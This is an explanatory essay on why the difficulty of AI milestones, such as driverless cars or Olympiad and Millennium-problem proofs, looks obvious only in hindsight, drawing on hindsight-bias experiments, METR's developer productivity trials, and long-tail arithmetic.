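# Why the difficulty of AI milestones looks obvious only in hindsight

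## What it means to forecast how hard a milestone is

Researchers, companies and governments often want to know when artificial intelligence (AI) will first manage some particular task, such as driving a car with nobody at the wheel. A task of that sort, stated together with the level of performance it calls for, is a milestone. "Learn to cook" is not a milestone; "cook dinner for six without a recipe" is. To put a date on a milestone is to judge how hard it is, and forecasters have misjudged in both directions. Driverless cars arrived years late: virtually every major carmaker and technology company, as Scientific American's *‘Self-Driving’ Cars Begin to Emerge from a Cloud of Hype* recalled, had predicted widespread use by 2020. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school-age mathematicians, in July 2025, an outcome to which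 superforecasters (generalists with a proven record in forecasting tournaments) had in 2022 given a probability of 2.3%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

Both outcomes seem easy to explain now that we know them. Streets are full of odd events that no programmer thought to list, and a computer can check a mathematical proof. But people who know an outcome tend to think it was more predictable than it really was, which psychologists call hindsight bias.

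General rules about technology offer little protection against hindsight, because people can find one to explain a milestone whether it arrives early or late. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that key technologies often still seem decades away five years before they appear, even to scientists in the field. A reader on the discussion site MetaFilter objected that AI had the opposite problem, having been ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive.

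### Difficulty before the attempt

A milestone is hard or easy for a particular method, and the method that eventually works may not exist when the forecaster makes the guess. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, described a small example in *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, an interview with Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Litt came across a problem in a talk in 2016, tried it, got nowhere and solved it in 2024. One ingredient of the solution was a theorem that other mathematicians did not prove until 2023, so an estimate made in 2016 would have had to allow for a result that did not yet exist.

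Not knowing how a task will be solved can also make it look harder than it is. In the early days of computing, people assumed that a chess program would have to master thinking in general, because the only known chess players were human. The programs that followed searched through possible moves, which has very little to do with general intelligence. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox*, a 2023 essay on when to expect human-level AI, contrasts chess with driving, which looked easier than it is.

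Engineers working on driverless cars met their problems in sequence, because a car had to handle one problem before it could drive far enough to meet the next. It had to hold its lane before it would meet windblown rubbish, and cope with rubbish before it would cover enough miles to meet a fire crew. Later came the long tail, the many situations that are each rare but together make up a substantial share of what a system meets. Family doctors see the same pattern. Most of their patients have a cold or a bad back, but every few weeks one has an illness that the doctor sees only once in ten years, because there are so many such illnesses. For driverless cars, the tail included people putting traffic cones on the bonnet to confuse the vehicle, which nobody known to the writer at Second Thoughts had foreseen.

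How hard a milestone is depends as much on the reliability it requires as on the task. A cook whose soufflés rise four times in five is good by home standards but not reliable enough for a restaurant. Nick Rogers, head of engineering at Jaguar Land Rover, said in Autocar's *When will self-driving cars be a reality?* that the industry could get 80% of the way very quickly, but that once the car is in charge, only zero accidents will do. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever saying in 2023 that his Tesla "looks like it does everything" but still has a long way to go in reliability. Demonstrations show typical success, but most milestones worth forecasting require dependable performance. A film of a car handling one junction well gives almost no information about how many it would get wrong in ten thousand.

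### Wording

In 1950, Alan Turing found the question "Can machines think?" too vague to answer, so he replaced it with a related one in "relatively unambiguous words", as Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* recounts. Forecasters do the same when they write resolution rules, which fix in advance how a question will be settled. For example, two friends betting on whether it will rain this Saturday should first agree on whose garden counts and whether drizzle counts as rain.

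Small differences in a forecasting question's rules can change its answer. Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* (2024) covered only language models open to the public. A prediction-market question, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO) 2025?*, allowed any AI that kept to the contestants' time limits, provided that reliable publications reported the result within a month. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* records that in July 2025 OpenAI announced a gold-level score by an experimental model, which had worked through two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* described the medals announced by OpenAI and Google DeepMind as unofficial and the models as still in development. On a plain reading, these results met the market's conditions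 but left the Metaculus question open.

Forecasts on such questions usually appear as a median, which is either the middle forecast of a group or the date by which a forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The 21 people who answered the Metaculus question had a median forecast of December 2025, with a quarter of the probability falling before late June 2025 and another quarter after mid-September 2026. The median alone doesn't show this spread of more than a year.

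People disagree about whether a milestone has been reached even when they know the outcome. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (Levermore, 2023) scored the predictions AI experts made in that survey. A commenter working on a similar project reported there that Zach Stein-Perlman, of the research group AI Impacts, counted "write good Python code" as unmet. AI systems were writing Python code by then, but the survey question had specified a certain type of neural network working in a certain way, and the systems that succeeded worked differently. The experts had been forecasting a method as well as a result, perhaps without much noticing.

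*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) describes an unattractive choice in writing forecasting questions. Either the terms stay loose and forecasters talk about slightly different things, or the question writers spend a lot of effort pinning them down. A precise target also doesn't guarantee a usable forecast. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) tries to forecast milestones from public evidence and finds that, however well defined the criteria, the rate of progress can't be estimated without strong extra assumptions. Estimating a trend requires scores that are comparable from one year to the next.

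### Hard for people, hard for machines

Human difficulty is how hard a task is for people, which can be measured by the time or training they need or by how often they fail. Machine difficulty is how hard the task is for AI systems of a given period, which can be measured by how often they fail or by the computing power and data they need. Forecasters have direct experience only of human difficulty, so they are tempted to use it to estimate machine difficulty.

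A task's difficulty for people can be very different from its difficulty for AI. Researchers measure AI systems on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks that every system attempts. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) presents a benchmark of 85 visual puzzles, some of which involve counting the loops in a tangle or the regions in a drawing. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best of six leading models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, solved nine puzzles, or 10.6%. Three people is a small sample, but a larger one would not close a gap that wide. People find these puzzles far easier than Olympiad papers, on which models had won gold a year earlier.

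People disagree about whether the effort a task takes humans indicates how hard it is for machines. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* ranked past mathematical benchmarks by how long top humans need per problem, from about 0.1 minutes through 1 and 10 to about 100 for the Olympiad. AI systems had progressed through them in that order. Litt, in the interview with Epoch AI, thought solving time a poor measure. A professional mathematician might take longer over an Olympiad problem than a trained teenager, because the professional lacks the same motivation and is not confined in research to a small set of known techniques. Both views can hold, since human solving time has matched the order of AI progress fairly well within a family of similar tasks but can mislead badly across families, as the visual puzzles show.

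A forecaster can try to estimate directly how hard a task is for machines. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, distinguished two ways of forecasting. One extends the past trend in AI abilities. The other reasons from how much training data exists for a task, how hard it is to obtain reward signals (feedback during training on whether an attempt succeeded), and what resources the human brain uses for it. With the second approach, a forecaster could in principle foresee that a task is about to become easy before any system can do it. But forecasters have to decide how much weight to give each consideration, so they can reach opposite conclusions from the same list.

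### Before and after

An advance judgement is an estimate of a milestone's difficulty or date that somebody recorded before knowing the outcome. A judgement after the fact is often better informed about the task. Litt told Epoch AI that "maybe the best way to judge it is after the fact", by looking at the structure of a finished proof and seeing that it was not so hard. He also saw a danger that people would declare a problem easy because a model had solved it. Under that definition, no problem a model solves could count as hard.

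Naming a hard problem in advance keeps people from deciding it was easy once AI solves it. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's observation that with earlier results one could still ask whether AI was solving famous problems that "turned out to be easier for AI". That explanation was not available here, because people had singled out this problem as a warning sign for decades. As late as July, Metaculus forecasters expected the proof in the 2040s, and just before the announcement they expected it around 2035. Mowshowitz allows that many of them do not keep their forecasts current, so their real view was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near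 2026.

Litt's record is unusually useful because he gave dates, odds and reasons. In March 2025 he offered 3:1 that AI would not, by 2030, autonomously write papers to match the best few of 2025 at a cost comparable to that of human experts. In January 2026 he predicted that AI would not autonomously solve any of the Millennium problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, within ten years. He said models had not yet invented an interesting definition or built a theory, and could not do any task that takes a person six months. By February he expected to lose the 2025 bet, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). On August 28, OpenAI assigned about 10,000 AI agents to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow, and they solved it within 88 hours, according to Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1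 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

Litt had been less sceptical than the experts in one survey. Their median forecast for when AI would prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals was 2066, according to a table in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*.

### A test for explanations

When an explanation of why a milestone was hard or easy sounds obvious now, it is worth checking whether anyone gave it before the outcome and whether it stood out from rival explanations at the time.

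The first check is too lenient by itself, because so many people write about AI that someone has argued for almost everything. In the online essay *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, the writer regretted not having foreseen that companies would connect early general-purpose AI to the internet for profit, which made the old debate about whether an AI could escape from confinement largely irrelevant. To the writer's knowledge, nobody had highlighted the possibility. A commenter pointed to publications from 2015 and 2018 that discussed these financial incentives, and the writer jokingly complained, "You hid it in chapter 22 of a book!" The reason had been published, but a well-read person who had bought the book still missed it.

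In *The month AI conquered math*, Alberto explained the breakthroughs of 2026 by saying that mathematics is easy for AI because its answers are the most checkable of any major field, so developers can reward a model for correct ones. This explanation passes the first check. Erdil had listed the cost of reward signals among the determinants of difficulty in March 2025, and Litt himself suspected that models did better in areas where data was easier to generate. It does much worse on the second. Litt knew these points but gave more weight to others, and Metaculus forecasters had access to all of this in July 2026 and still said the 2040s. Mathematicians could also check proofs in 2016, when no machine could write interesting ones, so checkability may explain why mathematics came before other sciences, but it cannot by itself explain why the breakthroughs came in 2026.

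The second check also has a weakness, because whoever decides that a reason "stood out" usually knows how things ended. Forecasts recorded at the time help with this. If the people who stressed a reason also gave earlier dates or longer odds than their peers, we can see how much weight they put on it and compare that with what others said when they had the same facts.

### What each kind of evidence can show

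Once many dated predictions have resolved, researchers can count how often they missed and in which direction. But these error rates cover only resolved questions, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cautions that forecasters who do well on short-term, well-specified questions may do badly on distant, vague ones, such as when AI will match people in general. Older predictions about such questions help little, since most were informal and nobody tracked them.

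Case histories record who gave which reason, when they gave it, and what engineers found when they tried to reach the milestone, all of which a score leaves out. But people choose surprises to write about, so a handful of famous cases cannot establish how often forecasts fail.

A laboratory experiment can show what people would have thought without knowing the result, which a score or a history cannot. A psychologist gives two groups the same facts, tells only one group the outcome, and asks both how likely that outcome was. Any consistent difference between their answers comes from knowing the outcome.

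## Experiments on judging a problem before and after knowing the answer

Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 paper *Hindsight ≠ foresight* describes the experiment that started fifty years of research on hindsight bias. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar war between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, which began in 1814. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and the mountains suited their raids. The British commanders were used to fighting on plains, and their troops suffered from heat and cold. The war could have ended in victory for either side, or in a stalemate with or without a peace settlement.

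In the English-language version, Fischhoff randomly assigned 100 students to five groups of 20. One group read only the passage. The other four also read a sentence saying which of four endings had really happened. Each of these groups got a different ending, so three were told a false one; in fact, the British won. All the students then estimated, in light of the passage, how probable each ending had been.

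| Ending | Mean estimate, students who read no ending | Mean estimate, students who read this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate, peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The last column adds up to about 171%. All the groups read the same passage, so they can't all have been right about how likely their ending had been.

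Fischhoff repeated the test with a second group on the same war, and with passages about a near-riot in Atlanta and two patients in psychotherapy. That made 24 comparisons, and in every one, students who had read an ending thought it more probable than students who hadn't. The gap averaged 10.8 percentage points and ranged from 3.6 to 23.4. The increase was proportionally largest for endings that had looked unlikely.

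The students also rated how much each fact in the passage had mattered, on a seven-point scale. One fact was that British officers learned to be careful only after some bad defeats. In a Hebrew-speaking class, students who had read no ending gave it an average of 4.28. Those who thought the British had won gave it 5.78, and those who thought the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.11. The fact seemed more important to students who had a British victory to explain. Reasons why an AI milestone was easy or hard can also seem more important once people know the outcome.

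Some of this may be reasonable, because a result tells people something about the world. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, gave the example of an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. If the first four draws produce two of each colour and the fifth is blue, it makes sense to put the chance of blue at a little over 50%. A student who reads that the Gurkhas won might likewise conclude that they were stronger than the passage suggested.

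Fischhoff's next two experiments ruled most of this out by asking about people's opinions rather than about the war. In one, 80 students read an ending but had to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates for that ending were still 9.2 points above those of students who hadn't known it. In the other, students guessed the answers of students at other universities who hadn't known the ending. Those who had read an ending guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who hadn't. Anyone judging today what AI researchers should have expected in 2016 is in much the same position as the students who guessed after reading an ending.

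### Remembering a forecast

People can also misremember their own predictions. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked Israeli students to estimate the probabilities of fifteen possible outcomes of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Chairman Mao at least once or the Americans and Soviets agreeing on a joint space programme. Some time after the trips, the researchers asked the students without warning to recall the probabilities they had given. The students then marked which events they thought had happened.

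About three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they thought had happened. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. For events they thought had not happened, only 57% tended to remember giving lower probabilities than they had, which could easily be chance. Fischhoff and Beyth suggested that people may barely notice reports that something did not happen. If so, reaching an AI milestone should distort people's memories of their predictions more than failing to reach one.

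As far as the students knew, 10% of the events they had originally given a 0% chance happened, as did 16% of those they had given 5%. But very few of the events they remembered rating below 30% had happened, so the past seemed to them to hold few surprises. Fischhoff and Beyth described how this could affect someone's planning. Suppose a person gives an event a 30% chance, sees it happen and remembers having said 50%. That person resolves to be ready for 50% events in future, and is surprised again when the next 30% event happens.

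Only about half of the students were in class for the second round. The researchers mailed questionnaires to the others, but those who replied may not have been typical.

### How big the effect is

An average shift of eleven points would raise a 20% estimate to 31%, which is still far from obvious. In Fischhoff's first experiment, only 2.1% of the students who were told an outcome called it certain.

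Pooled results also suggest a modest effect. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a small average correlation, 0.17, between knowing an outcome and judging it more likely. They estimated that the bias would change the decisions of between 0% and about 25% of people, depending on the task. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an effect of d = 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.42. Here d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. At 0.39, the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of the people who don't. The 1991 correlation converts to a d of about 0.35, close to the 2004 figure. Guilbault and colleagues also found larger effects for almanac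 questions, such as the distance between two cities, than for real events.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, closely repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore the ending. With 890 participants, they found an effect of d = 0.60, 1.5 times the pooled figure. According to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, they also repeated a 1977 experiment by Paul Slovic and Fischhoff on whether a scientific finding seems more repeatable to people who already know it, and found d = 0.40 with 608 participants.

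But Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study of Fischhoff (1975)*, found no difference between judgements made with and without knowing the outcome among 431 people in Brazil. They registered their plan in advance, so they couldn't choose their analysis after seeing the data. An unplanned analysis pooling all their comparisons gave d = 0.12. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a second failed replication from 2024, but its title and main finding are so close to the Brazilian study's that it is probably the same project. That leaves one clear success and one clear failure. The effect is probably real, given how many experiments have found it, but its size in any particular group is uncertain.

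### What a good story adds

If the laboratory effect is this modest, something else must help make real outcomes look obvious, possibly the explanations that come with them. Fischhoff's students got a single sentence about how the war ended, whereas people who hear about an AI breakthrough usually also hear why it happened. Roese and Vohs (2012) concluded in *Hindsight Bias*, a review of a field that had produced more than 800 papers, that the bias is greater when people have a better story about the outcome.

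Roese and Vohs divided hindsight bias into three parts. Memory distortion is a mistake about one's own earlier forecast ("I said it would happen"). Inevitability is a belief about the world ("It had to happen"). Foreseeability is a belief about oneself ("I knew it would happen"). One part can occur without the others. Somebody who never made a forecast about driverless cars can't misremember it, but may still believe the delay was bound to happen. Stories mainly affect the belief in inevitability, because they link each event to the next until no other ending seems possible.

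Surprise may reduce hindsight bias by reminding people how little they had foreseen. Roese and Vohs found that a surprising outcome can also increase the bias, but only when people come up with an explanation that makes sense of it. This fits the way people talk about AI, where a result stays surprising while it puzzles everyone but soon starts to look overdue once it has a neat explanation.

When people explain an outcome they already know, their explanation is usually too simple. Most people can see that drought, heavy rain or locusts could ruin next year's harvest, but they tend to settle on one cause when explaining why last year's was poor. In several experiments that Roese and Vohs reviewed, people who had to think of two explanations for an outcome showed more hindsight bias than people who had to think of ten. Two explanations come easily, and people mistake that ease for a sign that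 the outcome was certain. So "driving is full of rare cases" may be more convincing as the only reason self-driving is hard than as the first of ten reasons.

People who feel responsible for a bad result tend to insist nobody could have seen it coming, while bystanders tend to say they knew it all along. Roese and Vohs give setbacks at work as an example of the first situation, and lost elections and matches as examples of the second. An engineer whose product is five years late can therefore underestimate how predictable the delay was, while a columnist writing about it can overestimate this.

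### Reducing the bias

Telling people about hindsight bias does not protect them from it. Fischhoff wrote in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) that warnings have no discernible effect, but that helping people reconstruct how things looked in the past might work. Guilbault and colleagues likewise found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it than in other studies.

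Roese and Vohs were more hopeful about one technique, "consider the opposite", in which people explain how things could have turned out differently. In a 1988 experiment, doctors read a patient's symptoms and several possible diagnoses, then learned which was correct. Those who had to give a reason why each diagnosis might have been right showed less hindsight bias than the others, but still showed some. The less encouraging meta-analysis doesn't necessarily contradict this, because it averaged over many methods of reducing the bias, and one good method could be hidden among several useless ones.

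Asking people to list ways that things might have gone differently can also backfire. Someone who struggles to think of a seventh may conclude that the outcome was inevitable. Roese and Vohs recommended stopping at two or three.

Expertise does not reliably reduce hindsight bias. The 1991 meta-analysis linked expertise to a smaller bias, but the 2004 one, which defined experts more strictly, found no relation.

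Someone who wrote down a forecast can look it up instead of relying on memory. Having made a forecast without recording it helps much less. Fischhoff and Beyth also asked students who had made no predictions before Nixon's trips what they would have predicted. These students inflated the probabilities about as often as those trying to recall real predictions. Even with a written record, a forecaster can read "20%" and still feel that the outcome was inevitable. It helps more to record the reasons for the forecast and the other outcomes that seemed possible, because these are hard to reconstruct in hindsight.

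*Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, a follow-up to a 2023 study by Groß and colleagues, reports that people in the original study misremembered their earlier estimates after learning either the true value of the thing they had estimated or the values of other things of the same sort. News about one AI milestone might similarly change what people remember thinking about another, so it may be worth keeping records of forecasts of related milestones too.

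It is less clear how much hindsight bias harms the next forecast. Roese and Vohs cite an experiment in which researchers induced hindsight bias about horse races, and participants became more confident and more willing to bet. Silverstein (2025), in *Hindsight and Numeric Confidence*, reported knowing of no empirical evidence that the bias raises confidence in later judgements. That may be too sweeping, but there should be more evidence for a claim that so many people repeat.

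### Seeing the solution

An AI milestone is more like a problem that somebody has to solve than an event like the war or the presidential trips. Colleen Kelley and Larry Jacoby studied how people judge the difficulty of problems in *Adult Egocentrism* (1996), using anagrams. Participants unscrambled words and judged how hard other people would find them. Some had read the solutions earlier in the experiment. They solved those anagrams faster and then judged them easier for other people. They had judged difficulty by their own effort, which is sensible unless they have already seen the answer.

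Kelley and Jacoby also showed some participants each anagram next to its solution. Because these people had not solved the anagrams themselves, they had to rely on general ideas about what makes an anagram hard. Their judgements matched the real difficulty less well than those of people who had solved the puzzles. Mathematicians sometimes read a finished proof and decide that the problem was easy, which is rather like judging an anagram with the answer beside it.

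Economists use the term "curse of knowledge" for the general problem that people who know something find it hard to imagine not knowing it. Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber named it in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (1989). They showed participants what certain companies had really earned and paid them to predict the forecasts of people who hadn't seen the figures. The participants' predictions leaned towards the real earnings, even though this cost them money. Trading in a market cut the error by about half. In a better-known experiment, from Elizabeth Newton's 1990 dissertation at Stanford, people tapped out the rhythm of famous songs on a table and estimated how many listeners would recognise them. They expected about half to do so, but listeners named only 3 songs out of 120. The tappers could hear the tune in their heads, which must have made it hard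 to believe that the listeners heard only knocks.

### Judging before the answer

People who don't yet know the answer to a problem may be unable to tell how close they are to it. Janet Metcalfe and David Wiebe tested this in *Intuition in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving* (1987) by asking participants to report every fifteen seconds how "warm" they felt, meaning how near to a solution. On algebra problems, warmth rose steadily. On insight problems, whose answers tend to arrive all at once, it stayed low until just before the answer came. An example of an insight problem is to work out when a patch of lilies covered half a lake, given that it doubles in size every day and covers the whole lake on day 60. Participants could also predict which algebra problems they would solve, but not which insight problems.

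Some AI milestones probably resemble algebra problems, in that people can see and measure progress toward them. Others may depend on an idea that nobody has had yet. For those, forecasters can infer very little about how long is left from a lack of visible progress.

Where the steps are familiar, people tend to be too optimistic about their own work. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked psychology students when they would finish their honours theses. On average the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5, and only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted. Even their estimates for the case in which everything went as badly as it possibly could averaged 48.6 days, about a week too short.

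The same research found that people did not underestimate how long other people would take. This could help explain why forecasts miss in both directions. Carmakers who promised driverless cars were predicting their own projects, while forecasters who put a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2030s or 2040s were mostly predicting other people's work.

People also overrate how well they understand the things they make predictions about. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets. Participants then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how a device worked and rated their understanding again. Their ratings dropped, though the drop was smaller for other kinds of knowledge, such as the plots of films. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the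 illusion of explanatory depth. A forecaster who feels sure that a machine will soon drive a car, or never will, could try the same exercise by listing each thing the machine would have to do.

### Software developers with and without AI

Most of these experiments used puzzles or short texts. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research group that measures what AI systems can do, tested professionals on their own work in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025).

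The 16 developers in the trial maintained large open-source projects. They had worked on these projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real jobs, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and estimated how long each would take with AI and without it. METR then randomly decided, with equal odds, whether AI was allowed for each job. The developers completed 246 jobs of about two hours each and recorded their time. When they could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available between February and June 2025. METR paid them $150 an hour.

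Before starting, the developers expected a job that would take 100 minutes without AI to take 76 minutes with it. After the study, they believed such a job had taken 80 minutes with AI. The measured times were 19% longer when AI was allowed, which is equivalent to 119 minutes for the same job. METR later gave a confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer.

Outside experts were even further off. Becker and colleagues asked 34 specialists in economics and 54 in machine learning to predict the result, and paid them more for better answers. For the 100-minute job, the economists predicted 61 minutes and the machine-learning experts 62. Both groups knew the design of the trial, which projects were in it and how many of the developers had used AI tools before.

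The developers could generally tell which jobs would take longer. Their forecasts of how long each job would take correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, both with AI and without. But they were wrong about whether AI would speed them up or slow them down.

Using the tools for months did almost nothing to correct the developers' estimates. This may be because each developer did each job only once, either with AI or without it, and never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Unlike Fischhoff's students, who thought they knew the outcome, the developers still didn't know the answer to METR's question after finishing the work. People at work are often in the same position, judging how hard something was without ever getting a result to check their opinion against.

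Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers already knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add. The projects were big and complicated. The models lacked unwritten knowledge about how things were done on the projects, and they were unreliable, so developers accepted fewer than 44% of their suggestions. The developers also expected too much of AI and so used it when it didn't help. Screen recordings showed that with AI allowed, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the AI's output.

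The experts had forecast a speed-up of nearly 40% even though they knew about some of the conditions on that list, including the size and age of the projects. The list can make the slowdown look predictable in hindsight.

The trial was small, and Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code. The result also went out of date quickly. METR (February 2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals ranged from a clear saving to a 9% slowdown, so neither result rules out AI having no effect.

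METR thought the true time saving was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do unaided. These were often the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to join. It called the data very weak evidence of how much the speed-up had grown.

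After its experiment ran into trouble, METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April (METR, 2026). Their median claim was that AI made them three times as fast. For questions about the value of their work, the medians were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR had expected this gap, since people use AI for extra jobs that are quick to do but not worth much. It also reviewed seven people who had answered ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

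METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR thought this was probably because they knew about the first trial and had corrected for it, but said they might have overcorrected or had different work. If the first explanation is right, learning about a measured error in one's own field may help more than a general warning about bias.

### Experts and unsolved problems

None of these experiments asked experts how hard an unsolved problem was and then asked them again after someone had solved it. The participants were mostly students, and their anagrams and algebra problems took minutes and had answers the experimenters already knew. The developers are the closest to the experts who forecast AI, but they were judging familiar tasks that they could certainly finish. A research problem can last for decades, and its difficulty may depend on a tool that does not yet exist.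 People might judge research problems better than anagrams because they have longer to think, or worse because nobody has solved a similar problem.

Fischhoff's design would be hard to use on a famous problem like the Riemann hypothesis, because it needs a group of experts who haven't heard the result. The design of the Nixon study would work, because it compares people's memories of their forecasts with the forecasts themselves. Metaculus has a record of when its forecasters expected the proof, and a few months from now a psychologist could ask them to recall what they predicted.

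## Why rare cases hide difficulty: the arithmetic

Even a forecaster with no hindsight bias would misjudge some milestones, because early progress on a task with a long tail of rare cases gives very little information about how much work remains.

### A million situations

Suppose a driverless car can meet a million types of situation, and the frequency of each type is proportional to 1/rank. The second most common type then occurs half as often as the most common, and the thousandth a thousandth as often. Word frequencies in a language roughly follow this pattern, which linguists call Zipf's law.

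If engineers have dealt with the k most common types, the share of encounters the car can handle is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k divided by the same sum continued to 1/1,000,000. For large k, this harmonic sum is very close to ln k + 0.577, where ln is the natural logarithm. It is 7.49 for the first thousand types and 14.39 for the full million, so the first thousand cover 7.49/14.39, or 52%, of encounters.

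| Commonest types mastered | Share of encounters covered |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52% |
| 10,000 | 68% |
| 100,000 | 84% |
| 237,000 | 90% |
| 866,000 | 99% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of types mastered adds about 2.3 to the sum, which raises coverage by 16 percentage points. A car that has mastered one type in a thousand can handle half of its encounters and would look good in a film. To handle 99%, the sum must reach 14.25, so ln k must be 13.67 and k about 866,000. A type of that rank comes up once in about 12.5 million encounters, so the engineers could wait a long time to learn that it exists.

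Nobody knows whether driving follows Zipf's law, and the result of this arithmetic depends heavily on assuming that it does. If frequency fell with the square of the rank instead, the 61 most common types would cover 99% of encounters. Forecasters need to know the shape of the tail, where there is the least data.

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a 2018 talk at a NASA workshop, the self-driving safety researcher Philip Koopman compared two imaginary worlds in which a car drives a million miles on average between dangerous surprises. The first world has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. The second has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. After a billion miles of testing in the first world, the car has encountered every kind about ten times, and with luck the engineers have fixed them all. In the second, it has encountered about 1% of them,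 and fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

Early in testing, the engineers couldn't tell whether there were few or many kinds of surprise. Even with only 100 equally likely kinds, there is a 63% chance that the first ten surprises will all be different.

### Counting what turned up once

*The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (Good, 1953) gives a method, credited to Alan Turing, for estimating how much remains unseen. If a sample of N animals includes n₁ species that appear exactly once, the chance that the next animal belongs to a species not yet in the sample is about n₁/N.

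If we remove one animal from the sample, its species will be missing from the rest only if it was the only one of its kind, which is true of n₁ of the N animals. The next animal we see is in much the same position as the one we removed, so the chance that its species is new is about n₁/N.

After a billion miles, each of Koopman's worlds has produced about 1,000 surprises. In the world with 100 kinds of surprise, almost certainly no kind has turned up just once, so the estimated chance that the next surprise is a new kind is about zero. In the other world, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises are of kinds that have turned up just once, so the estimate is 99%. With a million situations that follow Zipf's law, a car would meet about 4,650 of them exactly once in its first 10,000 encounters, so the chance that the next encounter is a new situation is about 47%. That chance is still 15% after a million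 encounters and 2.6% after ten million.

Both n₁ and N come from a record of encounters, so nobody can make the estimate for a task that no machine has attempted. The estimate also applies only to conditions like those in the record, so a record from dry suburbs gives no estimate for snow. And Good pointed out that the sample doesn't reveal how many species are missing, so an engineer can learn how often something new will turn up but not how many new things are left.

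The estimate is also least dependable at high reliability. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) cites earlier work showing that the ratio between the estimate and the true value may never converge, however large the sample, unless the tail is regular enough. An error of a tenth of a percentage point is harmless when the true figure is 15%, but it makes the estimate useless when the true figure is 0.01%.

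### Steps in a row

Engineers count reliability in nines, so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. A job with many steps needs more nines per step than it needs overall. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, a job of 100 steps succeeds 0.99¹⁰⁰ of the time, or about 37%. At 95% per step, it succeeds 0.6% of the time. For the whole job to succeed 99% of the time, each step must succeed about 99.99% of the time.

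People can keep a long job from failing by checking it along the way. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) gives a formula for how often they must check. To keep a 90% chance of no errors between checks, someone would have to check every 10 steps if each step is 99% reliable, and every 105 steps if each is 99.9% reliable.

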